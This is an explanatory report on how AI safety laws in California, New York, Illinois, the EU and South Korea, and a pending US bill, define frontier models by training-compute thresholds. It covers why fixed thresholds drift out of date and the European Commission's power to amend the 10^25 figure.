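# How AI laws update their definitions and thresholds

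## How AI laws set thresholds and who can change them

Several governments now regulate the most advanced AI models separately, and most identify them by the amount of computation used in training. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois have written a threshold of 10^26 operations into their statutes. South Korea's government uses the same figure, and the European Union uses 10^25.

When a law sets its threshold at a fixed amount of computation, a new model that matches today's best with a third of the computation can fall outside the law. In California, only the legislature can change the threshold, after a state department has given advice. In the EU, the European Commission can amend it directly, and in South Korea the government sets it by decree. A bill before the US Congress would let one official raise the threshold but not lower it.

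### What the number counts

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one arithmetic step by a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOPs a developer uses to train a model. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies.

The count is a total, like the distance on a car's odometer, not a speed. Engineers use almost the same abbreviation for a chip's speed, which causes confusion. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, for example, explains the Korean threshold as a number of operations per second. A machine that fast would finish a training run of 10^26 operations in one second. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second would need more than 3,000 years, and ten thousand such chips would need about four months.

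California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A "foundation model" is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The total includes the compute used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations in the first training run and another 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning therefore has a frontier model, although neither stage exceeds the threshold alone. Compute used to answer users after training does not count.

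### Why legislators chose compute

Legislators want to cover dangerous models, but compute measures danger only indirectly. It is a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are in turn a proxy for its risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that compute is still a practical measure because capabilities tend to rise with training compute, other people can measure and verify the amount, and developers can estimate it before training begins. Parameter count and dataset size share most of these advantages, but compute tracks performance more closely and is harder to manipulate.

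Each alternative has drawbacks. Nobody can test a model's capabilities until the model exists, which is too late for a rule about how to develop it, and good benchmarks for general-purpose models are hard to build. Risk is even harder to measure. The number of users is easy to count but on its own indicates little about danger. The paper also considers a novelty test, under which a model would leave the regulated class once regulators understood it well enough. The class would then adjust over time, but regulators would still need a proxy or procedure to decide which models belonged in it.

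California's legislature put much the same preferences into law. When the state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions in Senate Bill 53, it must consider how early a developer can tell whether the law will apply, how simple that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria heavily favour a compute threshold, though they do not require one.

The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. It was meant to apply until the Department of Commerce had written fuller technical conditions. It was deliberately set high, at least partly so that it would cover only models that went beyond any regulators had yet seen. When *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* appeared about a year later, the most capable models had used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer.

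### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

A threshold can be over-inclusive, covering models the law was not aimed at, or under-inclusive, missing models it was aimed at. California's legislators acknowledged both problems in the findings that open Senate Bill 53. They wanted to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They also accepted that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need more legislation.

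A fixed compute threshold can become both too narrow and too broad. As algorithms become more efficient, developers need less compute to reach a given level of capability, so powerful models can fall below the threshold. As hardware gets cheaper, firms that nobody had in mind can afford a training run of 10^26 operations.

Two versions of an earlier California bill, SB 1047, each added a second test to a compute threshold. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. To keep efficient models covered, it also included any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. The final version covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. At 2024 prices, every training run of that size cost more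 than $100 million, so the cost test would have excluded models only as compute became cheaper. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the New York legislature's first version of the RAISE Act combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a $100 million cost floor. It also covered models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, if the compute for the smaller model cost more than $5 million. That clause addressed one form of under-inclusion. The amended act has neither the clause nor the cost floor.

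### Definitions made by legislatures and by agencies

A legislature writes a statutory definition into an act, while an agency writes a regulatory definition into a rule, using a power granted by statute. Which kind of definition contains a threshold largely determines how the threshold can be changed.

An agency faces fewer veto points than a legislature, so it can write more detailed definitions and revise them more often. It can also employ specialists, while a legislator's office has to cover every subject. A statute takes longer to pass, but it has more democratic legitimacy because elected members voted for it, and it is more durable because a court has fewer grounds for striking it down. A statute also outranks an agency's rules, so an agency may clarify a term that the legislature has defined but generally cannot override the definition. If a statute sets a threshold of 10^26 and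 gives no power to change it, an agency cannot lower it to 10^25. Many American regimes therefore use both, with a broad definition in the statute and a technical one in a rule that the agency keeps up to date.

Agencies move faster than legislatures, but they are still slow. Under the US procedure called notice and comment, an agency publishes a draft rule, collects and answers public comments, and publishes a final text, which normally takes effect 30 to 60 days later. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* puts the time from first notice to final rule at several months to several years. For economically significant rules, a White House review typically adds several months. An agency may skip steps for "good cause", and in October 2023 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule on sales of advanced AI chips to China. Congress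 can also shorten the procedure by statute or set a deadline for the final rule.

Agency definitions have been less secure since 2024, when the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. For decades, federal judges had deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of a statute that was silent or ambiguous. An agency can still define a term when Congress has expressly told it to. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a handbook for people who draft AI laws, therefore goes too far in concluding that policymakers can no longer leave definitions to executive agencies.

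A dispute over electric motors shows the difference. A federal energy statute defined "small electric motor" loosely, and in 2010 the Department of Energy issued a rule that applied the term to motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. In 2011 the court upheld the rule because it found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable. Today the department would have to show that Congress had implicitly given it the power to settle the question, or persuade the court that its reading was the better one.

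A legislature that wants an agency to move a compute threshold has to write that power into the act. A power to adjust the quantity of compute might not allow the agency to switch to another measure if compute stopped being useful. A very broad power may conflict with the US Constitution, which limits how much Congress may delegate. The current test is lenient and requires only that a statute contain an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. Justice Gorsuch has argued for a stricter test, under which Congress would make the policy decisions and agencies would fill in details.

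### Thresholds in late 2026

The American texts define a frontier model in almost the same way. Cavello and colleagues found that drafters of AI laws often reuse entire definitions. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version of New York's law matches California's on which models it covers. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which contains the amendments, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both repeat California's wording almost exactly, including the rule that later training counts. All three states also impose heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", one with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

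The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also borrows the definition, but the text that one of its sponsors posted misprints the threshold as "10✖26", which literally means 260 operations. The intended figure is plainly 10^26, which the same sponsors had used in a broader discussion draft. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares that draft with the state laws. The bill was still in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

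Accounts of the Korean decree differ slightly. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) gives the figure in the government's notice as at least 10^26 operations. The International Trade Administration, a US agency, gives it as more than 10^26 and lists two other criteria: the use of state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights.

| Law or bill | Status | Training compute | Other tests | Who can change the number |
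|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | More than 10^25 | Commission can designate models on other criteria | European Commission |
| California, SB 53 | In force | More than 10^26 | Extra duties above $500 million annual revenue | Legislature, after yearly advice |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | More than 10^26 | Extra duties above $500 million annual revenue | Legislature, after yearly advice from 2028 |
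| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | More than 10^26 | Extra duties above $500 million annual revenue | Legislature, after yearly advice from 2029 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | In force since 22 January 2026 | 10^26 | State-of-the-art technology; broad impact on fundamental rights | Government, by decree |
| US FRONTIER Act | Bill, introduced 23 July 2026 | More than 10^26 | Extra duties by revenue and AI spending over three years | Under Secretary of Commerce, upwards only; otherwise Congress |

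The European threshold is ten times lower than the others and works differently. Under the American definitions, a foundation model is a frontier model if and only if it crosses the threshold. In the EU, a model that crosses 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which would make it a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", the top class in the AI Act. The Commission can also decide to place a model in that class even if it falls below the threshold, based on criteria such as its benchmark performance and number of users.

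### Ways a threshold can change

Several of these routes can exist side by side in one law.

- New statute: the legislature replaces the definition, as New York did with amendments that, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the governor signed on 27 March 2026.
- Agency rule: an agency alters the number under a power in the statute. The EU's nearest equivalent is a delegated act, by which the Commission amends non-essential parts of a law unless Parliament or Council objects.
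- Advisory review: an official body recommends changes to the definition but cannot make them, as in California.
- Decree: the government fixes the number in a legal text that ranks below the act, as in South Korea.
- Designation: an authority decides that the law covers a particular model or company.
- Guidance: an authority explains how it reads the law and leaves the number alone. South Korea's science ministry issued guidelines alongside the decree, as IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes.
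- Automatic formula: the definition adjusts without any new decision, as the May 2024 version of SB 1047 would have done by measuring later models against those of 2024.
- Reference to an outside standard: the law gives effect to a document that another body maintains, either in one fixed edition (static) or as that body revises it (dynamic).

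## Why fixed compute numbers go out of date

A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate every year. As training runs grow, the law covers more models than it was meant to, and it also misses some that it should cover because training becomes more efficient.

These trends call for opposite corrections, since a legislator worried about covering too many models would raise the number and one worried about covering too few would lower it. The right choice depends partly on how fast each trend is moving and on what the law is for.

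### Growing training runs

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a page the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026. At that rate, the largest training runs grow tenfold in about 17 months, which is the gap between the European threshold of 10^25 operations and the American one of 10^26. Most of the growth comes from higher spending. Training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year, while performance per dollar has improved by about 50% a year.

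Developers often keep their training compute secret, so any count of models above a threshold is an estimate. Epoch AI's list, which runs to about mid-2025, includes 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 operations and 22 more that are probably below that threshold but might not be. Only two models on the list have estimates above 10^26. They are xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26, which Epoch labels speculative).

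When a developer reveals a model's size and the amount of training data, or the number of chips and the training time, Epoch calculates compute from those. Otherwise it often works backwards from benchmark scores. When Epoch tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model with an estimate of 6 × 10^25 could be on either side of 10^26. The method also assumes that compute tracks performance, so its estimates are not independent evidence that it does. Epoch declined to apply the method to Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro because it would overestimate the compute used by a newer, more efficient model.

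Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would cross each threshold by the end of 2028. They first estimated how fast the total compute available for AI would grow. Past data suggested 6.3-fold a year and another researcher's forecast suggested 3.4-fold, so they took an average of 4.1-fold, giving the lower figure three times the weight. They then assumed that 40% of the total would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

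Finally, Kumar and Manning divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the year's largest received about 90% of it, and models in the next tenfold band about 9%. They assumed this pattern would continue. They let the largest model take roughly 5% to 50% of each year's training compute, filled each band with randomly chosen models until its compute ran out, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90% interval in brackets.

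| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 (0–0) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

The number of new models above each threshold rises every year. Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and the actual counts all fell inside the intervals. This test gives only limited support because they had fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023. The counts also differ from the number of models a law would cover. They include some models that are available only in China and some that predate the EU's obligations, while modified versions of a model could add to the total.

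Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) separately reached a similar projection. It estimated that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one, and that more than 200 would by 2030.

Both forecasts depend on the largest runs continuing to grow, and the public record since then is mixed. Fivefold annual growth from Grok-3's release in February 2025 would have produced a run of more than 2 × 10^27 operations by February 2026, yet in July 2026 Epoch AI still named Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, as the largest known run. Developers may have stopped disclosing their biggest runs. They may also have found better uses for the compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes GPT-5 as a break in the trend towards larger training runs, and reports that the big companies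 were spending heavily on experiments to find better training methods. If so, the count above 10^26 could turn out well below the forecasts, and over-inclusion would develop more slowly than seemed likely in 2025.

Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that moves with the frontier. If a law covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest one trained so far, the median forecast would stay at 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. That would give a regulator a steady workload, but it would also release a model from regulation as soon as other developers had trained much bigger ones, even though the model would be no safer. Kumar and Manning point out that the choice between a fixed and a moving threshold depends on whether a model's risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from its position relative to the frontier.

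### Falling compute for the same capability

Suppose the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of g each year. A capability that needs T operations today will then need T/g^t operations after t years. If T = 10^26, g = 3 and t = 3, that is 10^26/27, or about 3.7 × 10^24 operations, which is below even the European threshold.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites three sources whose estimates of g range from 3 to 60. Because g compounds every year, the highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 20 after one year and 8,000 after three.

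| g (per year) | Compute that matches 10^26 after three years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 20 months |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 12 months |
| 16 | 2.4 × 10^22 | 10 months |
| 60 | 4.6 × 10^20 | 7 months |

Even at the slowest rate, in the top row, a threshold meant to mark a fixed level of capability is ten times too high after about two years. The bottom row is hard to believe, because it implies that a developer could match a 10^26 model with about a hundred-thousandth of the compute that Google used for Gemini Ultra in 2023. A rate measured over two years may not last for three, and the formula also assumes that the compute needed for every capability falls at the same rate.

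Anthropic gave unusually direct evidence of this in December 2026, when it stated that its frontier models had mostly used no more than 10^26 operations, and in many cases considerably less, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026). The figure includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Forum user Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

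When a US executive order first set a threshold of 10^26 operations in 2023, no known model had been trained with that much compute. Three years later, models far more capable than any from 2023 are below the threshold, so the American state laws do not treat them as frontier models. Most of them are probably still above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, applies this to a stricter regime, in which governments would ban training above a threshold. They would have to keep lowering the threshold and eventually monitor small clusters of chips as well as large data centres. He thinks governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

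### Why estimates of g differ so much

One way to estimate g starts from a scaling law, an equation that relates a language model's error in predicting text to its size and its training data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average error, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the amount of training data. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became. Researchers fit E and the other constants to results from real models. To measure progress, they replace N and D with effective quantities that grow with the calendar year Y, counted from a reference year Y₀:

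effective N = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀))

effective D = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Suppose effective model size grows at a yearly rate a, and the effective amount of training data at a yearly rate b. If a is 0.5, a model performs like one about 1.65 times as large from the year before. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size (N) times the amount of training data (D), so the compute needed for the same error falls each year by the factor g = e^(a + b). If a + b is 1.1, g is about 3.

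That is about what Ho and colleagues found in 2024 for models from 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three similar estimates from other methods. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, which makes g about 2.8. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4 in 2025. Gundlach and colleagues estimated about 3 from prices. They measured how fast the cost of reaching a given performance with open models fell, then divided out the falling cost of hardware. They used open models because competition should keep profit margins from distorting the result.

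The high figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which fits a trend line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of capability with the least training compute. By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given level fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year.

The figures differ partly because the researchers counted different things. Ho and colleagues concentrated on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. MIRI's figure also includes everything developers do after pretraining, which has produced much of the recent progress. The two figures also cover periods that barely overlap, so both could be right for their own years.

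Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the level of capability chosen as the target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* illustrates this with an older study of image recognition, in which Hernandez and Brown found a 44-fold fall in the compute needed to match AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. Early models could have reached an easier target with a little more compute, so progress in algorithms would have looked small. If the target had been hard enough, early models might never have reached it at any scale, and nearly all the improvement would have been attributed to algorithms. Recent benchmarks tend to be hard for older models, which pushes estimates up.

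In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah said that a 16-fold to 26-fold yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score seemed reasonable, or perhaps slightly high. He thought 60-fold was an overestimate and 3-fold was too low. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the fall at several-fold a year, and possibly tenfold or more, but warns that changing some of the statistical assumptions could shift certain estimates by almost a factor of ten. It also calls "algorithmic progress" something of a misnomer, since better training data contributes as well.

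A legislature could not safely write any of these rates into an automatic formula. If it assumed that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, and the true factor was 16, its adjusted threshold would be about 28 times too high for the original capability after two years.

### Distillation

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from a larger "teacher" model's answers, which is easier than learning the same patterns from raw text.

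*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes an early and very successful case, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero. For a given position, its network generated likely moves and estimated the chance of winning. The program then ran the network thousands of times to search through possible continuations, which produced better moves but took much more computation. After 25,000 such games, DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search had favoured. The improved network could then immediately produce some of the results that had previously required a long search, and DeepMind repeated the cycle many times.

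When a student model learns from examples produced by a teacher model, the student's count of training operations may be small, because most of the computation went into training the teacher and running it to produce the examples. California's definition does not mention the compute used for a teacher. Two models with the same count can therefore differ greatly in ability if one of them had a strong teacher.

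Distillation probably also explains some of the disagreement about g. A distilled model looks extremely efficient when researchers compare its scores with its own training compute, so a line through each year's most efficient models will tend to run through distilled ones. That may be the right measurement for a law's purposes, since the law counts compute in the same way. It is less useful for estimating how much compute a developer would need to reach the capability without a teacher model.

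### Inference scaling

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI showed that o1 scored higher on a hard mathematics test when it used more compute on each problem during inference (the running of a finished model). Developers now rely on this kind of scaling. The leading score on Epoch's index of AI capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

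Ord argues that inference scaling threatens to break the whole approach of regulating by training compute. He draws on research that compared the two kinds of compute and found that ten times more inference often helps as much as 3 to 10 times more pretraining. From this he takes a rule of thumb, in which each factor of ten counts as one order of magnitude:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

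Under the rule, a model trained with 10^24 operations and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute should perform about as well as one trained with 6 × 10^26 operations, since the exponent is 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. Ord rounds this to 10^27. The research behind the rule would support anything from 10^26 to 10^28, but even the low end reaches the American threshold.

He concedes that many techniques hit a plateau, after which extra inference compute doesn't improve results. A model from the GPT-4 era could not have made good use of 100,000 times its normal amount. But by the time he wrote in 2025, models could use more compute before reaching a plateau, and OpenAI had shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. The gains are largest on tasks where someone can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, or where a person would need a long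 time to work it out.

A defender of thresholds can reply that inference scaling is available to everyone, so if two models get the same amount of inference compute, the one with more training should still do better. Ord's own rule supports this. Suppose one model has 10^24 operations of training and another has 10^26, and the larger model needs ten times as much compute for each word it produces. With equal inference budgets, the smaller model can write ten times as much, which is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude of training compute. This reduces the larger model's lead from two orders of magnitude to 1.3, or about twentyfold.

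So the reply justifies using compute to rank models, at least when their developers use similar methods. When methods differ, even the ranking can be wrong. Transformer reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any previous model, yet evaluators did not find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

The reply is a much weaker defense of a fixed number. If better inference techniques lift every model, then a model just under the 10^26 threshold can do more each year, and it no longer marks the level of danger that legislators had in mind. Inference is also becoming more plentiful. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Barnett offers some reassurance, since dangerous amounts of inference may be possible only on large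 clusters, which governments could monitor.

If the legal count included inference compute, the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another, because inference compute, unlike training compute, depends on how each customer uses the model. Ord suggests a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24, for models whose later training lets them benefit from heavy inference. He admits that this would be more complicated and leave fewer clear cutoffs.

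Some inference takes place during training, and this could lead more models to cross the thresholds. A developer can have a reasoning model write high-quality text or solve problems, keep the best results, and train the next model on them. If a lack of good training data held back pretraining, this could make training runs start growing again.

### The dispute over compute as a proxy

The debate over whether compute is a good enough proxy for risk took shape in 2024. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, called compute thresholds shortsighted. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises her argument that the relationship between training compute and risk is not stable, and that more compute does not always mean more risk. Thresholds also ignore what happens after training, even though much of a model's capability can depend on how people use it.

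Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds in the same year, but for a more limited purpose. According to Kumar and Manning, Heim and Koessler support using them as an initial filter to pick out potentially risky general-purpose models for regulators to examine more closely. On that view, compute doesn't have to measure risk accurately, as long as it separates the few models worth examining from the rest.

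Hooker's criticism does not refute Heim and Koessler's case, because a crude filter can still save a regulator a great deal of work. But flagging too many models is a much smaller problem than missing a dangerous one, since a closer look can clear the harmless models, though this takes time, while a missed model never gets that look. Distillation, inference scaling and efficiency gains all cause the filter to miss models, so they weaken the case more than the growing number of models does.

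The defence also depends on there being a second stage. The EU has one, at least in part, because the Commission can designate models, but the American state definitions rely on the threshold alone.

Most later work accepts compute thresholds as a first filter, with conditions. Ansari reports that Pistillo and colleagues accept thresholds as a practical tool but want them paired with capability evaluations and monitoring after release. Erben and colleagues, who wrote the most detailed technical defence of the EU's approach, also leave inference compute as an open problem. Ansari considers thresholds necessary as a first screen but insufficient as a system of regulation. He goes further than most in saying that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier, which is true if it means that compute alone cannot predict what a model can do. But developers are still raising their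 spending on compute several-fold a year, so it would be wrong to conclude that it has stopped mattering.

There is less agreement on whether to raise or lower the numbers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. Barnett holds that a threshold has to fall as efficiency improves. These positions serve different aims. A regulator who wants to supervise the few most advanced developers needs a threshold that rises as frontier models use more compute, while one who wants to control a particular dangerous capability needs a threshold that falls. Most of the laws do not clearly choose between these aims, so whoever revises the threshold has to choose.

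A different measure might stay useful for longer. In late 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, the prediction error L in the scaling law above. A more efficient model reaches a lower loss with the same compute, so a limit on loss would account for better pretraining methods without anyone having to estimate g. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss figures in response, but cautioned that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits. Developers measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so it does not reflect the stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. California's count of operations at least includes that stage. Benchmarks would measure the finished model more directly, but using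 them in law raises other difficulties.

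## The European Commission's power to amend the systemic-risk threshold

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, change the threshold of 10^25 operations without proposing a new law. It can do this by adopting a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, where national governments sit, objects. By the end of 2025, France, Germany, industry lobbyists and some prominent AI researchers had called for a revision, but the threshold was still 10^25 in December 2026.

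### The wording of Article 51(3)

Under Article 51(1), a model is classed as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that it belongs in the class. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, though its developer may try to rebut the presumption.

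Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend "the thresholds listed in paragraphs 1 and 2" and to supplement benchmarks and indicators. It must do so in light of technological developments, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware, "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". *Article 51*, a page on the Commission's AI Act website, gives the wording after the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amended the Act in July 2026. The page marks the passages that the Omnibus changed, and it marks none in Article 51.

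### A duty without a date

In EU legislation, "shall" normally creates a duty, while "is empowered to" leaves a choice. The Act uses both phrases for different delegated acts, so the "shall" in Article 51(3) presumably creates a duty. But that duty applies only "when necessary", and the Act lets the Commission decide when that is. The Act sets no deadline, no regular interval and no measurable trigger such as a number of models above the threshold.

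Other parts of the Act are stricter about when the Commission must act. Article 112 requires it to consider once a year whether the list of high-risk uses of AI needs amending, but does not require this for the compute threshold. The Omnibus added a power to adopt delegated acts on AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The final text, which the Council of the EU (2026) published, requires the Commission to adopt those acts by 2 August 2027.

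EU law lets a member state sue the Commission for failing to act, and a missed deadline makes that failure easier to prove. Sweden sued after the Commission missed a December 2013 deadline for delegated acts on endocrine disruptors, chemicals that interfere with hormones, and the EU's General Court ruled in Sweden's favour in 2015. Article 51(3) sets no deadline, so a government suing over it would have to prove that a revision had become necessary, and EU courts give the Commission wide latitude on complex technical questions.

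So in practice, the Commission largely controls the timing. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes this as the general position for EU laws that don't specify when the Commission must adopt secondary measures. But if the Commission itself concluded that the 10^25 threshold no longer reflected the state of the art and that a change was necessary, the word "shall" would oblige it to act.

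The Act's preamble also describes the number as an initial threshold that the EU is expected to adjust over time (Recital 111). Recitals are not legally binding, but courts use them to interpret the binding articles.

### Raising or lowering the number

The Commission may "amend" the threshold, which allows it to raise or lower it. The US FRONTIER Act bill would permit only increases.

Article 51(3) gives two examples of technological change: better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The first is a reason to lower the threshold, but the second can be a reason to raise it, so the examples do not establish which direction is right.

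The Act's definitions give limited guidance on amending the threshold. Article 3 defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This relative standard suggests that the threshold should change as those models advance. The definition of systemic risk, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, seems more absolute because it covers effects on the EU market and foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. However, it limits systemic risk to risks that are specific to high-impact capabilities, so the relative standard applies there too.

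On balance, the Act supports a threshold that tracks the most capable models. That threshold could stay the same or even fall if developers build those models through better methods rather than larger training runs.

### How far the power extends

Article 51(3) refers to thresholds in paragraphs 1 and 2, but paragraph 1 contains no number. The reference may be a drafting slip, or it may mean that the Commission can set thresholds for the benchmarks and indicators that paragraph 1 mentions. The Commission could do much the same under its separate power to supplement those benchmarks. For instance, it could specify that a certain score on a certain test indicates high-impact capabilities. Such a rule could cover an efficient or distilled model trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations.

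In a 2016 case between the Parliament and the Commission, the Court of Justice held that a power to amend a law allows the Commission to modify or repeal parts of it, while a power to supplement a law allows the Commission only to add detail. The Commission can therefore replace 10^25 with another figure and add benchmarks alongside it. It probably could not remove compute from Article 51(2) and base the presumption on something else, such as pretraining loss, because its power covers the thresholds, not the choice of measure.

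CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, argues that the compute thresholds depart from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not depend on a particular technique, and may quickly become a poor proxy for risk. The Commission could not resolve this objection by changing the number. It could address part of it by adding benchmarks, but the rest would need new legislation.

The Commission also cannot use this power to add or remove duties for companies whose models are classified as having systemic risk.

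### The limit to non-essential elements

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), one of the EU's founding treaties, is the legal basis for all delegated acts. It allows a law to give the Commission power to supplement or amend only "non-essential elements" of that law, and the law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power. Parliament and Council must decide the essential elements themselves. In a 2012 case about patrols at the EU's sea borders, the Court of Justice held that a provision is essential if adopting it requires political choices that belong to the legislature.

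Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would probably pass this test. Parliament and Council made the political choice to impose extra duties on the most capable models, and they expressly left the number for the Commission to update. But the number also determines which companies have those duties, so a large enough change would itself be a political choice. A threshold of 10^30 would be far above any known training run, so the presumption would apply to no known model, and a court might well annul the change.

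Article 290 also limits the Commission's reasons for changing the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), a July report for the regulatory news service MLex. Relief for local firms is not one of the grounds in Article 51(3). To raise the threshold to the level they wanted, the Commission would have to show that the new number reflected the state of the art.

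### How a delegated act takes effect

Article 97 sets out the procedure for delegated acts under the AI Act. The Omnibus amended it to add two new powers, and the European Commission's *Article 97* shows the current version.

The Commission must first consult experts designated by each member state. These experts advise but do not vote. A 2016 agreement between the EU institutions governs the consultations. For the new powers, according to the Council of the EU text, Parliament and Council receive all documents at the same time as the national experts, and their own experts can attend the meetings. The Commission normally also publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment.

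After adopting the act, the Commission notifies Parliament and Council together, and they have three months to object. Either can extend the period by three months. The act can take effect sooner if both tell the Commission that they will not object. If the Commission notified them of a new threshold on 15 January 2027, for example, the period would run until 15 April, or until 15 July with an extension.

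Either Parliament or the Council can block the act on its own, but neither can rewrite it. If the Commission adopted a threshold of 10^26 and Parliament wanted 3 × 10^25, Parliament could only reject the act and hope for a better one. Objecting is also hard, because Article 290 requires a majority of all members of Parliament, so absences and abstentions count against the objection. In the Council it requires a qualified majority, usually 15 of the 27 governments representing at least 65% of the EU's population, so France and Germany could not stop a lower threshold by themselves.

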